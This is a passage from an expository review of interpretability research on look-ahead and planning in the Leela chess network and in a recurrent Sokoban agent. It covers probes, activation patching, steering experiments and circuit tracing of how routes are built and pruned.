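| A, C, C | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that moved | Weak |

The ordering held for the third and fifth moves, and L12H12 mostly followed it too, both for moves one to three and for moves three to five. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. There were exceptions, such as puzzles of type 12334, where the head carried information from the third move although the rule predicts the fifth.

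For the seventh move, the ordering held only partly, and there is little evidence that the network represents the move at all. Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves, and he used looser criteria to select them because there were so few. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most puzzle types, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, since patching its square had a clear effect in most types of five-move puzzle.

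### One line of play or several

The findings above concern a single line of play. Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one, using puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about the next two moves after either one. The two lines also had to use different squares, and the winning line could not end in checkmate. Of some 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

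Patching the first square of either line, A or B, raised the odds that the network would start the other. Patching the third square of line B also often raised the odds of starting line A. The network was therefore using information about the later part of both lines.

That result supports look-ahead along two lines, but it doesn't show that the network compares them. Leela turns scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. If moves A and B have equal scores and share all the probability, lowering A's score by 1 takes A from 50% to 27% and B from 50% to 73%. B's log odds rise by 1, although nothing in the calculation of B's score has changed. Finding an internal comparison would require checking whether patching A's third square also changes B's raw score, before the conversion to probabilities.

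Cruz's own ablations suggest that the network processes the two lines separately. L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but no significant information between the lines. It connected squares from different lines only in some hand-made positions with two different checkmates. Each reported pattern is based on only 36 to 111 puzzles, and in half to two thirds of the puzzles the two first moves had noticeably unequal probabilities.

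Results are similar for BT4, a newer Leela network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks its activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable chess ideas such as the squares that an enemy rook defends, and lists the 100 features that most affect each candidate move. The lists for the network's top two moves overlapped by about 7% on average, compared with 0.17% for random lists. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features on the same move's list by 67% on average, but features on the other move's list by only 1.8%. The network seems to assess several moves in parallel and choose between them at the output. This is search in a loose sense, since the network generates several candidates and picks one, but there is no sign that it abandons one line and shifts its computation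 to another, as a tree search does.

### Calculation or stored tactics

Jenner and colleagues kept only hard puzzles that Leela solves, so their results cover a small, unusual set of positions and don't show how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. Keeping only solved puzzles doesn't seem to have created the signs of look-ahead, because Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs, somewhat weaker, in puzzles where the network finds the solution partway through its computation and then drops it.

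A more serious bias is that the first and second moves share a target square in 83% of the selected puzzles, against 47% before filtering. Most puzzles with a shared target square are sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were much stronger in these puzzles than in the remaining 17%, where zeroing the single weight in L12H12 did less than zeroing the other 4,095 together. So the evidence for look-ahead is good for sacrifices but much weaker for other puzzles, and the best-known component may be partly specialized for sacrifices.

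Leela learned from tree search, and its skill at these puzzles could come from compressing that search into its weights. The network may have learned a procedure that works out, for each new position, where a piece could go next and what it would attack from there. Or it may have stored many tactics that are several moves long, along with the squares they involve, and learned to recognise them. Recognising stored tactics would still be look-ahead in a weak sense, but the moves would have been worked out during training. *Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the findings of Jenner and colleagues show an algorithm or a form of reasoning.

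The piece-movement heads and the reuse of L12H12 at different distances favour a general procedure, because a stock of separate tactics wouldn't need machinery for working out what a rook could do from a square it hasn't reached. But the strong dependence on puzzle type, the different treatment of checkmates and the rapid fading by the seventh move are what one would expect from stored tactics. Cruz concludes that his results can't settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

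He suggests testing the network on positions that were absent from the training data, or on chess with slightly changed rules. New positions alone would prove little, since a stored tactic can apply to a new board. Changed rules could distinguish the two interpretations if the researchers controlled what the network learned about them. For example, they could give knights a new jump and train Leela further only on positions where that jump matters immediately, using targets that don't come from a deep search. They would then test it on puzzles where the jump first matters on the third move.

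A network that works out consequences from piece movements should solve many of these immediately, because its knight heads would apply the new jump from any square, including squares the knight reaches only later. A network that relies on stored tactics should fail them until it has trained on such combinations, because its stored tactics all use the old jump. The researchers would also have to confirm that the extra training had changed the knight heads. If it had only adjusted the scores in the last layers, a failure would not show how Leela handled the old rules.

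## Does look-ahead decide the move the chess network plays?

Puzzles that Leela gets right can't show what happens when look-ahead points to one move and the rest of the network points to another. Sandmann and colleagues found such cases by reading a move from every layer instead of only the last. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, first posted in August 2025 and since revised, they claim that Leela can work out the winning move partway through a forward pass and then play a different one.

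### Reading a move from every layer

Normally only the activations after the last layer reach the policy head, the part of the network that turns them into move probabilities. To get probabilities from layer 6, for example, Sandmann and colleagues ran the network as usual up to that layer and set everything the later layers would have added to zero. They kept the rescaling steps between layers, because the policy head was trained on activations that have been through them. Their method adapts the logit lens, a technique for reading next-word predictions from the middle of a language model, and adds no trained parts. This is an advantage here because some related methods train a decoder to imitate the final output from an earlier layer, and that training would penalise the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

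Leela's layers are numbered 0 to 14. The researchers treated each layer as a separate player that always makes the move that layer gives the highest probability, and they had every pair play 400 games.

| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

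Playing strength rises with every layer, but unevenly. Layers 6 to 10 together add only 89 Elo points, while the last layer adds about 600, which gives the full network an expected score of 97% against the moves read out from layer 13.

On 10,000 positions from computer games, the middle layers' ranking of the moves had little to do with the final ranking until about layer 12. In one puzzle, Black wins by giving up a knight on g3. The knight move ranked first after layer 6, with 27%. By layer 9 a queen check that loses the queen had overtaken it, and after layer 12 a rook move led. The knight move finished first with 88%.

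### Forgotten puzzles

In a forgotten puzzle, the winning move is the most probable at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the Lichess database for such puzzles, using much the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so that it could finish the winning line after being given the first move. Of the puzzles that passed these filters, 8,648 were forgotten and the network solved 23,601.

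In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. This move has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output. The network instead moves the queen back to c8, which loses.

This is fairly typical of forgotten puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the winning first move is usually a check or a capture. In 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, roughly one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

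Leela also has a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from the same activations. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Each of these evaluations takes a separate forward pass on the position after the move. At the puzzle position itself, the value head puts the chance of winning at 21.6% on average, lower than the chance of a draw or of a loss, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. Search picks the moves in Leela's training games and finds the winning move in almost all of these positions, so a value head that had detected the win should have given a high number. The 97.0% therefore shows that a one-move search using Leela's own evaluations would usually find the right move, but not that a single pass already evaluates that move as winning.

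### The look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles

In a forgotten puzzle, the network still gives the winning move some probability, so removing look-ahead should lower that probability further. Three tests had pointed to look-ahead in solved puzzles, and Sandmann and colleagues repeated them on forgotten ones.

The patterns were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the target square of the third move lowered the odds of the correct first move far more than patching an ordinary square. By the researchers' criterion, which a random square would meet 5% of the time, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 that links the third move to the first lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the checkmate puzzle, this lowered the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of the four other heads Cruz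 had linked to look-ahead, two behaved like L12H12 and two had no visible effect.

In forgotten puzzles, probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved ones. The researchers gave the probes the target square of the correct first move. In solved puzzles the network moves to that square, but in forgotten ones it moves elsewhere. So the result shows that the continuation can be decoded when the correct first move's target square is already known.

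### Could the middle layers be right for shallow reasons?

A middle layer might rank the right move first without any calculation. In the checkmate puzzle, the queen capture on f1 already led after layer 0, with 46% of the probability. Four queen captures, three of which lose, together had 98%, so the capture on f1 probably led because it was a capture. Most solutions to forgotten puzzles are captures or checks, and a puzzle can count as forgotten if the right move led at even one earlier layer. A network that runs through a series of crude preferences would rank many winning moves first by luck and then drop them.

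Sandmann and colleagues found that in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still the network's top choice after the last layer's attention step. The network then switched to another move in the feed-forward step, which processes each square separately and is its last calculation before the policy head. If the right move had been a lucky guess from an early layer, it would have had to remain the top choice through nearly the whole network.

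Their second answer is a more direct test. In 3,781 forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the look-ahead weight in L12H12 and the corresponding weight in a head that partly backs it up removed the move from first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when the researchers cut each head's strongest other weight instead. Because look-ahead information can travel by other routes, the researchers treat 32.2% as a lower bound on how often the right move depended on look-ahead.

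The 32.2% amounts to about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the forgotten set. For those, the evidence is fairly good that the network calculated the solution and then dropped it. Look-ahead may have played the same role in many others, but the tests show only that it raised the right move's probability, and a shallow preference for captures might explain the rest.

### Steering against safe play

If look-ahead is working, something else must push the right move down. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, and measured it with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program. Each term *c* scores one aspect of a position, such as the safety of the player's king. For each layer they calculated

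preference for *c* = sum over all legal moves *m* of *P*(*m*) × (change in *c* caused by *m*)

where *P*(*m*) is the probability the layer gives the move. If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 12 − 4 = 8. On ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

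To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations most increases the final output's preference for a given term. They averaged it over 10,000 positions from ordinary games and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. The best setting was to subtract, after layer 13, the direction for reducing the opponent's threats. This was a substantial change, since the subtracted vector was half as long as the average activation vector at that layer. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers chose the setting on a different set of 10,000 puzzles, so tuning did not inflate the 71.7%.

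Testing only on puzzles the network had failed can't show whether steering makes it fail puzzles it had solved. On the 10,000 mixed puzzles, steering led the network to solve 519 that it had failed without steering and to fail 129 that it had solved, about 1.5% of its earlier successes. The overall solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4% in tests that used half of the puzzles to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the solve rate.

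Steering with random vectors had much less effect. The researchers also considered whether the steering simply favours captures and checks, regardless of risk. Terms that track such moves closely tended to work better. But three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship would predict, and the fourth, for the player's own king, was close to the prediction.

These controls make it likely that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. They give less support to the idea that steering mainly releases solutions the network had already worked out. On the mixed set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of the ones that no layer had solved. Those rates imply that about 240 of the 519 new solutions were to puzzles that, by the researchers' own definition, had no solution to recover. Sacrifices and attacks win far more often in puzzles than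 in ordinary chess, so making a network more aggressive should raise its puzzle score even if it had no hidden solutions. Steering may both recover solutions and make the network more aggressive, which would explain the higher rate for forgotten puzzles.

### What training would have asked for

Sandmann and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that Leela's training rewards the wrong move in these positions, by running the tree search from that training on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the solution, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, they would have pushed the network towards the winning move. The researchers conclude that the network learned a preference that suits most positions but carries over to rare ones where it does harm.

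Of all the layers, the last does the most harm in forgotten puzzles, but it adds about 600 Elo points in play, so removing its influence everywhere would make the network weaker overall.

With search switched on, Leela corrects most of these mistakes. The table shows how often it plays the winning first move in forgotten puzzles, for different limits on the number of positions it can evaluate. The second row uses move probabilities read from layer 13.

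| Probabilities from | 1 position | 8 positions | 128 positions | 800 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 98.6% |

The zero follows from the definition of a forgotten puzzle. With the last layer's probabilities, the search takes longer to find the move, but a few hundred evaluations are almost always enough.

### Does finding a planner predict what a network does?

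Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a network can contain a working algorithm that does not determine its output. Their evidence supports this, since future moves are represented in forgotten puzzles and affect the probability of the right move, but the network plays another one. Their claim that the network computed the correct solution is harder to establish, because representing a line of play is different from judging that it wins. The value head's low estimate at the puzzle position suggests that this judgement was missing or weak. In the late layers, a general bias against sacrifices may have outweighed the support for a promising but uncertain one. Look-ahead would still be one influence among several, but this failure would be less strange than a network solving a puzzle and not using the solution.

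Finding look-ahead in Leela isn't enough to predict which move it will play. In 27% of the solved and forgotten puzzles combined, one of the network's layers ranked the winning move first but the network played a different move. The network's failure to play these sacrifices also doesn't show that it can't handle them, since the engine finds more than half of them with eight evaluations. In a forum post about their original findings, Jenner and colleagues called the results "only mildly useful for AI safety".

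A better prediction would require knowing how strong the competing preferences are and in which positions they conflict with look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safe play, and they ran their interventions on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks. They suggest that similar conflicts could arise in any model trained on a broad range of cases, and cite studies in which language models shown false examples represent the correct answer in their middle layers but then give a wrong one. Leela normally runs with an outside search that can correct such mistakes, which a model running on its own would lack.

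## Does a Sokoban network form, test and revise plans?

Leela's look-ahead might be a compressed record of the tree searches it learned from. This explanation doesn't apply to the Sokoban networks that researchers have studied, because they learn from reward alone. These networks also carry information over from one move to the next, so researchers can give them extra time before they act and watch what changes inside. Bush and colleagues tested whether one such network meets their three conditions for planning, which are forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

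### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small grid of floor and walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box in the mouth of a corridor can block the way to whatever lies beyond. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward but can make the level unsolvable in a way that matters only many moves later. A good player therefore has to work out the later moves before making the first push.

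In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on 900,000 randomly generated levels. The networks earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. They lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 points for every step.

Their most successful design was the DRC, or Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network with a memory, a set of numbers that it updates at each step. In a ConvLSTM the memory is laid out as a grid, and each cell is updated from its own numbers and those of its eight neighbours. The version that later researchers studied most has three such layers and runs all three in sequence three times before every move. Each run is called a tick, so each move follows nine layers of computation. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board, and these numbers persist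 from one move to the next. The network also feeds a summary of the whole board back to every square at each tick. The design contains no game simulator and no procedure for comparing moves.

### What the network does with extra time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, testing whether the network could cope with new situations, learn from little data and make use of extra thinking time, as one would expect of a planner. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while two networks with planning built into their structure solved 84% and 56%.

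One experiment tested whether the network could use extra time by forcing it to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network ran three more ticks with each step. This raised the success rate by about 5% on medium levels, which a smaller network had failed to solve in ten attempts. A plain LSTM without the grid didn't improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the DRC to test the effect of the extra time. Six idle steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On the levels that the network solved only with the idle steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The gain seems to come largely from avoiding hasty pushes.

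They then looked inside with a probe that reads, for each square, the direction in which a box will next move off it. The probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, although a typical level of ordinary difficulty takes about 30 steps to solve. Its overall F1 score was 86.4%. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of predicted moves that were right) with recall *R* (the share of actual moves that the probe found):

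F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The network also sometimes paced, walking in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such loops in medium-difficulty levels, most beginning within the first five steps. They argue that training favoured pacing because it gives the network more ticks of computation before an irreversible push.

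The decoded plans fit this explanation. On hard levels, the probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at matching moments outside loops, so pacing tended to begin when the plan was poor. F1 then rose 0.96 points per step inside loops and 0.60 outside them.

Interventions give stronger support. Forcing the network to stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained versions that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the networks waited more and looped less, while the combined number of waiting and looping steps stayed about the same.

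Pacing thus probably gives the network more time to compute, though some loops may be accidents. There is little sign that the network represents whether it is in a loop. A probe trained to detect this reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for a probe that always answers "yes". The loops show that extra computation helps, but not whether the network uses it to compare routes.

### Arrows on the board

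Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a grid-shaped memory would store its plan on the grid. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels:

- Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the next box to leave the square will be pushed.

The label is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event won't happen again in that level. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after it had finished. If the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up, the box's square and the next one are labelled "right" and the one after that "up", so the labels trace the box's route when drawn as arrows.

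The main probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. Each probe had one weight per number for each of five answers, or 160 parameters, which is too few to compute a route across the board. The baseline probe received only the raw board contents of the same square, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. Bush and colleagues also trained larger probes that took in the eight surrounding squares.

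Most squares carry the label "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by giving that answer everywhere. The researchers therefore calculated F1 separately for each label and averaged the five results. Averaged this way, their scores for the third layer come to:

| Probe sees | Agent direction, network | Agent direction, raw board | Box direction, network | Box direction, raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
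| One square | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Nine squares | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Seeing the neighbouring squares greatly improves a probe on the raw board but only slightly improves one on the network's activations, so the network has already gathered most of the relevant information at the square itself. The raw board is an easy baseline to beat, because even an untrained network of this kind would mix information from nearby squares. Still, the directions in which boxes will move many steps later are hard to obtain by mixing alone.

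The arrows may not count as a plan in the sense of a sequence of future actions. They show where each box will go but not which box goes first, and in Sokoban the order can decide whether a level is solvable. Much larger probes, with 10,240 parameters and a view of a whole layer, predicted the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board did, so the network doesn't seem to store a list of moves in order.

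The network does contain some information about order. Taufeeque and colleagues could decode which box the agent would move next with an F1 of 74%, and which target it would fill next with an F1 of 54%. The first condition therefore holds well for routes but less well for the order in which the network carries them out.

### Fifteen more ticks

If the network builds its plan step by step, the arrows should improve while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded the arrows after each tick. The F1 for both concepts rose over this period in all three layers. In hand-made levels, they saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, sometimes several at once, until the pieces met. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found that the decoded routes became longer and more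 accurate with thinking time.

The F1 score measures how well the arrows match what the agent later does, so a network that settled on a bad route would score as well as one that settled on a good route. The rising F1 shows that the plan takes shape over time, and the extra levels solved show that the result is often better, but neither shows how the network distinguishes good routes from bad ones.

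### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the arrows cause the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues made two sets of 200 levels, in which every level had a short and a long route to the same result. In the agent levels, the agent could take either route to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the box levels, three boxes stood next to targets and the fourth could be pushed to its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

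The researchers then steered the network by adding the probe's vector for "never" to every square on the short route at each step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

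| Layer steered | Agent levels, trained vectors | Agent levels, random vectors | Box levels, trained vectors | Box levels, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect is large, particularly in the third layer. The random vectors are a noisy comparison, since their success rates in the agent levels had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five sets. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tests.

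The direction vector marked only the first square of the longer route, and the network filled in the rest. In the published examples, the decoded arrows traced a complete new route after four steps. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, more in the agent levels than in the box levels. Much of the effect in the agent levels therefore comes from blocking the short path, as a wall would. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses the labels to choose its route, but it doesn't show that a few added vectors can create a whole new plan.

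Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 cases from standard hard levels. They edited the activations *h* with a probe vector *p* just enough to raise the probe's score to a chosen value α:

new *h* = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / |*p*|²

If the score for "up" is 12 and α is 30, the edit adds 18; if the score is already 35, it adds nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Changing the box direction on the current square changed the box's move in 49.3% of cases. Changing the agent's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases.

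Bush and colleagues found the opposite, that steering the agent was easier. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network gives priority to its box routes and uses the agent's directions as secondary guidance. That would reconcile the two results, because in the agent levels both paths lead to the same boxes, so the box routes don't determine which path the agent takes, whereas in a hard level the next push largely determines where the agent has to walk.

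### Plans and thinking time emerge together

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the copy could solve only when given five idle steps. Copies with more readable arrows gained more from the idle steps. The copies that gained most were also those in which the arrows improved most during the idle steps, which links the benefit to the change in the plan.

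On its own, this is weak evidence, because many abilities improve early in training and would correlate with one another. It does rule out the possibility that the network benefits reliably from extra time long before it has readable plans. Together with the steering results, it is good evidence that plans in the form of arrows drive both the agent's choice of route and its gains from waiting.

### Does the network evaluate its plans?

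For the second condition, Bush and colleagues show five hand-made levels in which the first decoded route can't work. In one, the arrows send a box down a corridor to the nearest target, where it would block the way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In five other levels, the arrows first send two boxes to the same target, then send one of them to a different target.

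One would expect these changes if the network predicted the consequences of a route and dropped bad ones. But the researchers chose the examples and designed the levels to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often a bad route gives way to a good one, or the reverse. Taufeeque and colleagues describe cases that point the other way, so a change of plan doesn't by itself show that the network has evaluated it. In one level, their network tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target. In another, where two paths are equally good, the agent takes three steps to the right, walks back and goes left.

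Bush and colleagues found some quantitative evidence in a test with corridors. Each level has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing this second box onto the entrance target is a tempting first move, but it makes the level unsolvable. The researchers built 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths and counted the idle steps the network needed to solve at least half of them. It needed none for a corridor of two squares, two for ten squares and three for 14.

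The time needed rose with the length of the corridor, which suggests that the calculation follows the corridor square by square. A stored rule such as "don't block a corridor that has a box in it" might also need time, because information has to travel across the grid. But a 14-square corridor has to bend to fit on an 8-by-8 board, so its end is at most seven squares from the entrance in any direction, and nine layers of computation could carry a simple signal that far within one move. In the examples shown, the arrows extended backward from the far end, and the first push changed once they had reached the entrance.

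The best evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from an experiment on 200 similar levels that it could not solve without extra time. Bush and colleagues added one direction vector at the entrance target, marking that the agent would walk through this square into the corridor. When they added it in the second layer, the network often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, while random vectors had much less effect. Marking the box's new direction in the same layer did no better than random vectors. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at or just after the second layer.

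Whether this counts as evaluation depends on how strictly evaluation is defined. A local rule that cancels a push onto any square the agent still has to cross would predict one consequence and act on it, so it could meet a weak version of Bush and colleagues' condition. Search would also require the network to compare several routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that their Sokoban network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. A probe on a whole layer could read the network's estimate of the total reward it will earn from a position almost perfectly. But when the researchers looked at the same quantity square by square, they saw no separate values for separate routes. The number of idle steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. They note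 that the network might still search using a measure of its own that they didn't test for.

One of their steering results may show the network evaluating its plans. The network often didn't follow an edited box direction when the push would have trapped the box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%, partly because they had three attempts. The network may be checking the proposed push against the rest of the route, or the unedited squares may contradict the edited one and outweigh it.

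### How to test evaluation directly

The simplest improvement would be to count revisions on a random sample of ordinary levels rather than on chosen examples. At each tick, researchers could decode the routes and use a search program to label each one as workable or not. If the network evaluates its plans, unworkable routes should disappear much more often than workable ones of the same length and age. A network that merely changes its arrows until they settle would drop both at similar rates. The search program already exists, as Taufeeque and colleagues used A* to find the best solutions to these levels.

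Researchers could get stronger evidence by steering the activations to write in a complete route, then stopping and measuring how long the route lasts. Half of the routes would work, and half would fail because of a single wall or blocked square near the far end, so the part near the box would look the same in both. If the network checks where a route leads, the faulty routes should vanish sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale, steering a box along a roundabout route for four steps in a nearly empty level. When they stopped, the agent switched to a shorter route. But the roundabout route would also have worked, so the switch might reflect a preference for short routes or just the end of the steering.

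Researchers could test whether the network compares routes by using a level with two open routes to the same target and patching in activations from a version where a wall blocks the first route far from the box. If the network compares the two, the arrows on the second route should strengthen before the agent moves and before the arrows on the first fade. If the second route appears only after the first has gone, the network is repairing one plan rather than comparing two. A more laborious approach is to trace the weights that extend and erase the arrows and find out what triggers the erasing.

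## How the Sokoban network builds and prunes a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, traced the weights that extend and erase routes in the Sokoban DRC that they and others had trained for the 2024 study. They inspected its activations by eye, guessed what each group of them represented, and used the weights to work out how the groups affect one another. They then tested their guesses by changing activations or weights and watching what the network did. Several automated methods for finding the important parts of a network had not worked well on this one. Their account is incomplete, but it covers how a route starts and grows, why it disappears, and how it prevails over a competing route.

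### Path channels

Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows using probes that combined all 32 numbers a layer keeps for each square. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the numbers one at a time. Each of the 32 numbers forms a channel, a map with one value for every square on the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total.

| Group | Channels | What a strong value on a square marks |
|---|---|---|
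| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave the square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's immediate next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels, which hold the network's routes. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. In some channels a strongly negative value marks the move instead, but the mechanism is the same. A route is a string of neighbouring squares, each with a high value in the channel for the direction of the next square.

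To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel's activity from simple facts about the board and the moves the network later made. For the box channels, the reconstruction had an average correlation of 66% with the real values, against 21% when it used only the present board. So these channels track future moves, but the labels leave much of their activity unexplained. They think part of the unexplained activity represents routes that the network evaluated and dropped, which don't appear in its later moves.

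The channels also store some of the order of the pushes. In many levels two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, and a single arrow on that square can't represent both. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for about ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box will move right from a square and another will later move down from it. The long-term "down" channel stores the later push, while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square. Once the first box has moved, the "right" channel turns off there and the stored "down" push passes into the short-term channel.

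### How a route starts and grows

The encoder, the first part of the network, turns a picture of the board into numbers for the recurrent layers. It uses kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. For a "box right" channel, these weights raise the values on squares just to the right of a box and just to the left of a target. A route therefore starts at both ends, with one segment leading away from the box and another leading into the target.

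Other kernels then lengthen the segments. If a square has a high "box right" value, a forward kernel raises the same channel on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel raises it on the square to the left, from which a box could arrive. Taufeeque and colleagues call these linear plan extension kernels. Turn plan extension kernels pass the value into the channel for a different direction, so a route can bend. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes usually bend only where the way straight ahead is blocked.

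Each kernel covers three squares by three, so a value can travel only one square per convolution. The network has several channels for each direction in different layers, which lets a route grow by several squares in a single step. On a 20-by-20 board, routes reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target within four steps. If growth depends on the number of layers, a network with fewer layers should need more steps to complete its plan. A comparison of recurrent Sokoban agents in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) is consistent with this. A four-layer agent started with plans that were more complete than those of a two-layer agent, which caught up over the next few steps.

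A kernel that extends every "right" value by one square would otherwise carry the route past the target or into a wall. The encoder and the entity channels cancel this overshoot by adding negative values at targets, walls and the squares next to boxes.

Individual kernels are messier than this description suggests. Taufeeque and colleagues show the clean pattern as an average over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels they plot for pushing a box down don't match it. The average may still describe the kernels' combined effect, since the network adds their contributions together.

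### How a blocked route disappears

The kernels that extend a route also pass on negative values. When a route runs into a wall, the wall causes a negative value at the last square, and the kernels carry that value back along the route, square by square, until that segment is erased.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process on a 20-by-20 level they built for the purpose. The segment growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because the weights for going straight are larger, then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the junction. The other branch then became active there and joined the segment coming from the box.

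To test whether the negative values caused this, the researchers made the values on the squares near the second wall positive. The route no longer faded, and the network tried to connect the two segments through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, on cases where part of a route lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions. Because they picked cases that already had a negative neighbour, the test can't show what share of abandoned routes disappear for this reason.

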